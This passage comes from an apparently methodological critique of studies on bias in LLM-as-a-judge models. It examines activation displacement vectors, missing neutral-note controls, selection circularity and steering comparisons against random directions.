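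The benchmarks also give some support to a shared effect, though nine are too few for a firm conclusion. Across them, the score changes from the two notes have a positive correlation of about 0.60. If only the verdict mattered, the correlation should be negative, because the favourable note would help most where the unfavourable note did the most harm. Both notes lowered scores the most on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by 2.46 and 0.78 points.

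Length and position probably don't explain the shared drop of 1.01 points. The revision notes are about as long as the reviewers' notes and appear in the same place, in the same kind of brackets, yet their shared part is close to zero. Something about reviewers or percentages seems to lower the score, or perhaps the judge gives lower scores to answers that mention their own approval. Activations could still change with length even if the score doesn't.

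### The missing neutral note

Xu and colleagues compare their vectors with random directions, vectors from other features and rewritten text, but none of their controls is an answer with a neutral note added. Every displacement they measure starts from an answer with nothing added.

Other studies of AI judges have included something closer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a judge's score moves toward an earlier score shown in the prompt. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

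- no added information
- a statement that the text was a revision
- the same statement with an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Compared with no added information, the full version changed the average score by between −0.71 and −0.01 points, and the interval lay below zero for seven of the eight models. The revision statement alone generally lowered scores less. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that this control is imperfect, because the full version adds the attempt number as well as the score.

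They also examined the probabilities that some models assigned to each possible score. Adding the full block changed these probabilities a lot, but changing the earlier score within it made comparatively little difference. This pattern was clearest in GPT-4.1. It resembles the result for the reviewers' verdict, where the presence of the note seems to matter more than its content.

However, the model that didn't respond was Llama-3.1-8B (change −0.009, interval −0.054 to 0.038), which Xu and colleagues used for most of their internal measurements. Llama-3.1-8B therefore doesn't lower its score for every note about earlier judgements, and a neutral control for the reviewers' note has to mention reviewers.

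In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked AI judges to compare a language model's summary with one produced by an older method. The summaries had correct labels, swapped labels, no labels, or a placebo badge that looked credible but gave no information. Their formulas compare each version with the unlabelled one. Subtracting the badge's effect from a label's effect would better isolate the effect of the label's content.

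Xu and colleagues' data already allow a better measurement. In the paper's worked example, the two reviewers' notes are identical except for "96%" and "19%". Subtracting the activation for the 96% version from that for the 19% version would cancel the effects of the brackets, the mention of reviewers and almost certainly the length. Elsewhere, though, the paper uses "unhelpful" in the unfavourable note, which changes the adjective as well as the percentage. The prefixes "GPT-4:" and "GPT-2:" differ by a single character.

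### Why both polarities end up far from the clean answers

Xu and colleagues mapped the activations using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat map while keeping the distances between them as close as possible to the original ones. At layer 25 of 32, the clean answers formed a tight cluster, and most of the edited ones lay far from it. This held for both favourable and unfavourable edits, and neither the judge's score nor the source of the question explained the clusters. They conclude that the separation reflects bias.

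It fits a shared effect of added text at least as well, since that would move both polarities far from the clean answers, whatever score the judge gives. The technical tone, one of the four edits on the map, adds no note, but a language model rewrote the whole answer and may have left its own traces. Telling the two explanations apart on the map would require a set of answers with harmless notes.

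Maps of the displacement vectors show different features gradually separating between layers 5 and 25 in all three models. This separation must come from something that differs between notes, but that could be their wording, because each note has essentially one template. Two harmless notes about different subjects would probably separate as well.

The paper contradicts itself about a second kind of map, made with principal component analysis (PCA). The main text states that PCA gives the same picture, but soon afterwards reports that clean and edited answers are mixed along the main components. The reason may be that the PCA map in the appendix contains only edited answers whose score moved by at least 2 points, while the mixed result may include all edited answers.

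### Equal lengths of activations

Xu and colleagues compared the average length of clean and edited activations. The gap was below 2% at every layer except the last, where it was 3.5%. From this they conclude that bias changes the direction an activation moves but not how far.

This doesn't follow, because two vectors of equal length can be close together or far apart. If both activations have length L and the angle between them is θ, the displacement has length

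‖d‖ = 2L·sin(θ/2)

If two activations both have length L, the distance between them is 0.09L when the angle between them is 5 degrees and L when it is 60 degrees. The result rules out only a systematic change in the activations' length due to the edits.

The mistake matters because Xu and colleagues use it to justify scaling all their vectors to length 1, so the paper doesn't report how long the displacements are. A reader can't tell whether the reviewers' note moves an activation further than the prefix "GPT-2:" does, or how either shift compares with the usual difference between two clean answers.

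### Agreement between six estimators

For each feature and layer, Xu and colleagues computed three summaries of the displacements (the mean, the geometric median and the first principal component) and three plane normals (from linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and a support vector machine). Averaged over three unfavourable features at layer 25, these are the cosines:

| Comparison | Cosine |
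|---|---|
| Among the three summaries of displacements | 0.93 to 0.98 |
| Among the three plane normals | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Between a summary and a normal | 0.55 to 0.65 |

The cosines of 0.93 and above suggest that a few extreme pairs don't account for the mean. The cosines between the two kinds of vector correspond to angles of 50 to 57 degrees, and some gap is normal.

Xu and colleagues take the partial agreement as evidence that both methods found a common axis without sharing any training signal. But both use activations from the same clean answers and the same selected edited answers. If every edited answer in a set has a note and no clean answer does, both methods will find the effect of the note.

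They also measured how many directions the displacements occupy at layer 25. The first principal component accounted for 39% to 47% of the variance, depending on the feature, and the first five together accounted for 83% to 89%. These percentages come from centred displacements, so they exclude any shift that all the pairs share.

The percentages were similar for all five features tested, including the exasperated tone, which barely changed the average score. Xu and colleagues suggest that this similarity reflects how the judge represents bias in general. It could equally reflect how the model's activations respond to any edit, or the rule that the score must change by at least 2 points in every pair. Computing the same percentages for harmless notes would help distinguish these explanations.

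The high cosine (0.94) between the mean and the first component suggests either that the software didn't subtract the mean displacement, or that the pairs mostly move along one line by different amounts. The second would be a real finding about how consistent the shifts are. The average cosine between pairs would help to test it, but the paper doesn't report that value.

The directions also partly agreed across the three models. Xu and colleagues compressed each model's activations to 1,024 dimensions, then used 500 clean questions to rotate the models into alignment before comparing their vectors. The cosines ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. Random vectors would give about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03. In the CogBias study, Huang and colleagues compared two models without aligning them, and their average cosine of 0.010 is what any two unrelated coordinate systems would give. The aligned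 result is more meaningful, but all three judges received the same templates, so the trace a note leaves in the activations would also carry over between models.

### Selecting the distant inputs

Xu and colleagues fit the planes only to edited inputs that lie farther from the clean centre than 90% of clean inputs, which makes the later separation partly circular. If an edit had no effect, edited and clean activations would have the same distribution of distances, but the edited inputs that passed the filter would all come from the top tenth. Distance alone would then separate them from the clean inputs with an AUC of 0.95. A flat plane would do less well, because distant points can lie on opposite sides of the centre.

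The filter passed 32% of unfavourable inputs at layer 5, 81% at layer 25 and 87% at layer 31. It therefore removed most of these inputs in the early layers but few in the late layers, where circularity is a smaller problem.

Even the 10% expected from an edit with no effect needs checking. The distance measure gives more weight to directions in which clean activations vary little, and estimating those directions takes a lot of data. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but the training set has only about 2,000 clean answers. Answers used to estimate the normal spread look closer to the centre than new clean answers, so the filter might pass much more than 10% of the new ones. The paper doesn't report what share of new clean answers pass.

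The pairs were selected by distance as well as by score, and the selection by score guarantees that every unfavourable pair shows a lower score. Repeating the analysis on all 4,500 pairs per feature would remove both problems.

### Detecting the edit and predicting a lower score

The AUC of 0.85 for predicting a lowered score came from a simple linear classifier. Xu and colleagues' most complex classifier scored 0.84. On the three benchmarks absent from the training data, the complex classifier fell to 0.75 and the linear one only to 0.82, so the linear directions seem to depend less on the subject matter.

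An AUC of 0.97 for detecting the edit is less impressive than it looks, because a plain text search could get fairly close without running the judge. Five of the seven unfavourable edits add fixed wording, such as "GPT-2:" or a note in brackets. The search could find all of those and guess on the other two, for an AUC of 5/7 + (2/7 × 0.5) = 0.86. A classifier trained on word counts would probably do better.

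Xu and colleagues compared their predictions of lower scores with those of a text-only detector, which scored 0.63. But that detector was GPT-4o-mini with no training examples, while the classifiers using activations had thousands, so the difference in performance doesn't show that the activations contain a clearer signal than the text.

Detecting the note also helps a classifier predict a lower score, so this test is less strict than it sounds. A clean answer can't lose points relative to itself, so it always belongs to the group with no lowered score. If clean answers made up half of that group, a classifier that detected notes perfectly but used no other information would have an AUC of 0.75. A better test would calculate the AUC separately for each note, using only answers that contain it. Detecting the note would then not help, and any success would have to come from differences in how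 the judge responds.

### Steering as a check on the measurement

Comparing activations can't establish whether a direction affects the judge's scores, so Xu and colleagues added their vectors to the activations of clean answers and recorded the new scores. They measured the change with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

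They then repeated each test at the same layer and strength, replacing the original vector with either a random direction (drawn five times) or a vector from a different biasing feature.

| Unfavourable feature | Edit in the text | Its own vector | Other features' vectors | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdict | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Person providing the answer | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
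| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Averaged over the six edits tested with random directions, the vectors built from the data had 5.9 to 11.1 times as much effect as the random ones. The paper claims a difference of at least an order of magnitude, but that holds only for the reviewers' verdict. The difference rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size changes the scores. But random directions are an easy comparison, and directions in which the judge's activations normally vary would be harder to beat.

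For each feature, vectors from other features had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the feature's own vector. All four features in this comparison add a note in brackets, and all the vectors come from pairs in which the score fell. The shared effect could therefore reflect disapproval, the presence of a note or the lower score.

The remaining difference is evidence against the simplest version of the last explanation, that each vector works only through a component for "lower score". If that were true, the vector with the largest component would beat the others on every feature, and the weakest would lose even on its own feature. Instead, each feature's own vector beat the average of the others. The comparison for citations is doubtful, because the table is supposed to use the first principal component at layer 31, but the figure for citations' own vector matches a plane normal at layer 30.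 The other three comparisons are consistent with the table's description. Each vector may still be specific to its feature's wording rather than its meaning.

The steering strength is also a problem. Xu and colleagues looked for the strength with the largest effect that still left at least 93% of the outputs as valid scores and kept the answers in a reasonable order. The chosen strengths ranged from 2.19 to 75.75, and in the table, each feature's own vector moved the scores about twice as far as the edit in the text did. This shows the effect a strong push along the direction can have, rather than the effect of the note. A closer check would add the mean displacement at its natural length and see whether the score falls about as much as it does with the real note.

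Most of the largest effects also occurred at layer 31, the last one, where the activation almost directly determines the score. The average effect in the middle layers was smaller, at 0.4 to 0.7 points, but it is better evidence that the direction matters before the judge has computed a score.

Xu and colleagues also subtracted the vectors from edited inputs whose scores had fallen. This closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the edited and clean score distributions. When they estimated the vectors on four fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the figures were 45% to 54%, so the result doesn't depend on testing the vectors on the same answers used to estimate them. But the held-out pairs had the same notes as the others and had also been selected for a lowered score.

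Subtracting a direction that represents "lower score" in general would also close the gap. A researcher could test for this by subtracting the vector from the model's activations on clean answers that scored badly because they were wrong. If those scores rise just as much, the vector isn't specific to the note. The most useful comparison would be with a vector built from neutral notes.

Xu and colleagues conclude that moving activations along the direction is sufficient to change the score. They don't claim that the judge's bias works only through that direction, and they describe tracing the effect through the model's components as a separate test. Their conclusion fits the steering results but leaves open what the direction represents.

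### When random directions work too

The CogBias study shows why such comparisons are worth running. Huang and colleagues subtracted their learned directions from the activations of two models and counted biased answers, such as choices that depended on the order of the options. They repeated this with 100 random directions of equal length. The figures are changes in the share of biased answers.

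| Family of biases | Llama: learned | Llama: random | Qwen: learned | Qwen: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Information processing | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Social | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.19 to 0.94), and the random directions did better in three of the comparisons. Directions at right angles to the learned ones gave similar results. A direction learned from one family worked almost as well on the others, with an average change of −0.13, compared with −0.14 on its own family.

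Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results fit a general disturbance of the model, but they treat the learned directions' 1.6% overall advantage as a sign that the directions capture something about bias. They call the advantage consistent, although it disappears in three cases out of eight. With 50 test items per family, chance could easily produce such an advantage.

Damage to the model may explain why any direction worked. In a preliminary test with ten very easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or more. The comparison with random directions used a strength of 1.5. A model that can no longer answer simple questions may also stop giving answers that count as biased.

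The study's summary obscures this problem by combining results from different strengths. The reported 26% to 32% reductions in bias came from strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 for Llama, but the finding that Llama kept its abilities on 25 benchmarks came from a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5% to 9%.

Xu and colleagues avoided this by requiring that the scores stay valid and keep their ranking. With random directions, at least 99% of the judge's outputs were still valid scores, and their rank correlation with the original scores was at least 0.95. The judge was working normally and its scores hardly changed with the random vectors, so the much larger change with the learned ones is evidence that those directions matter for the score.
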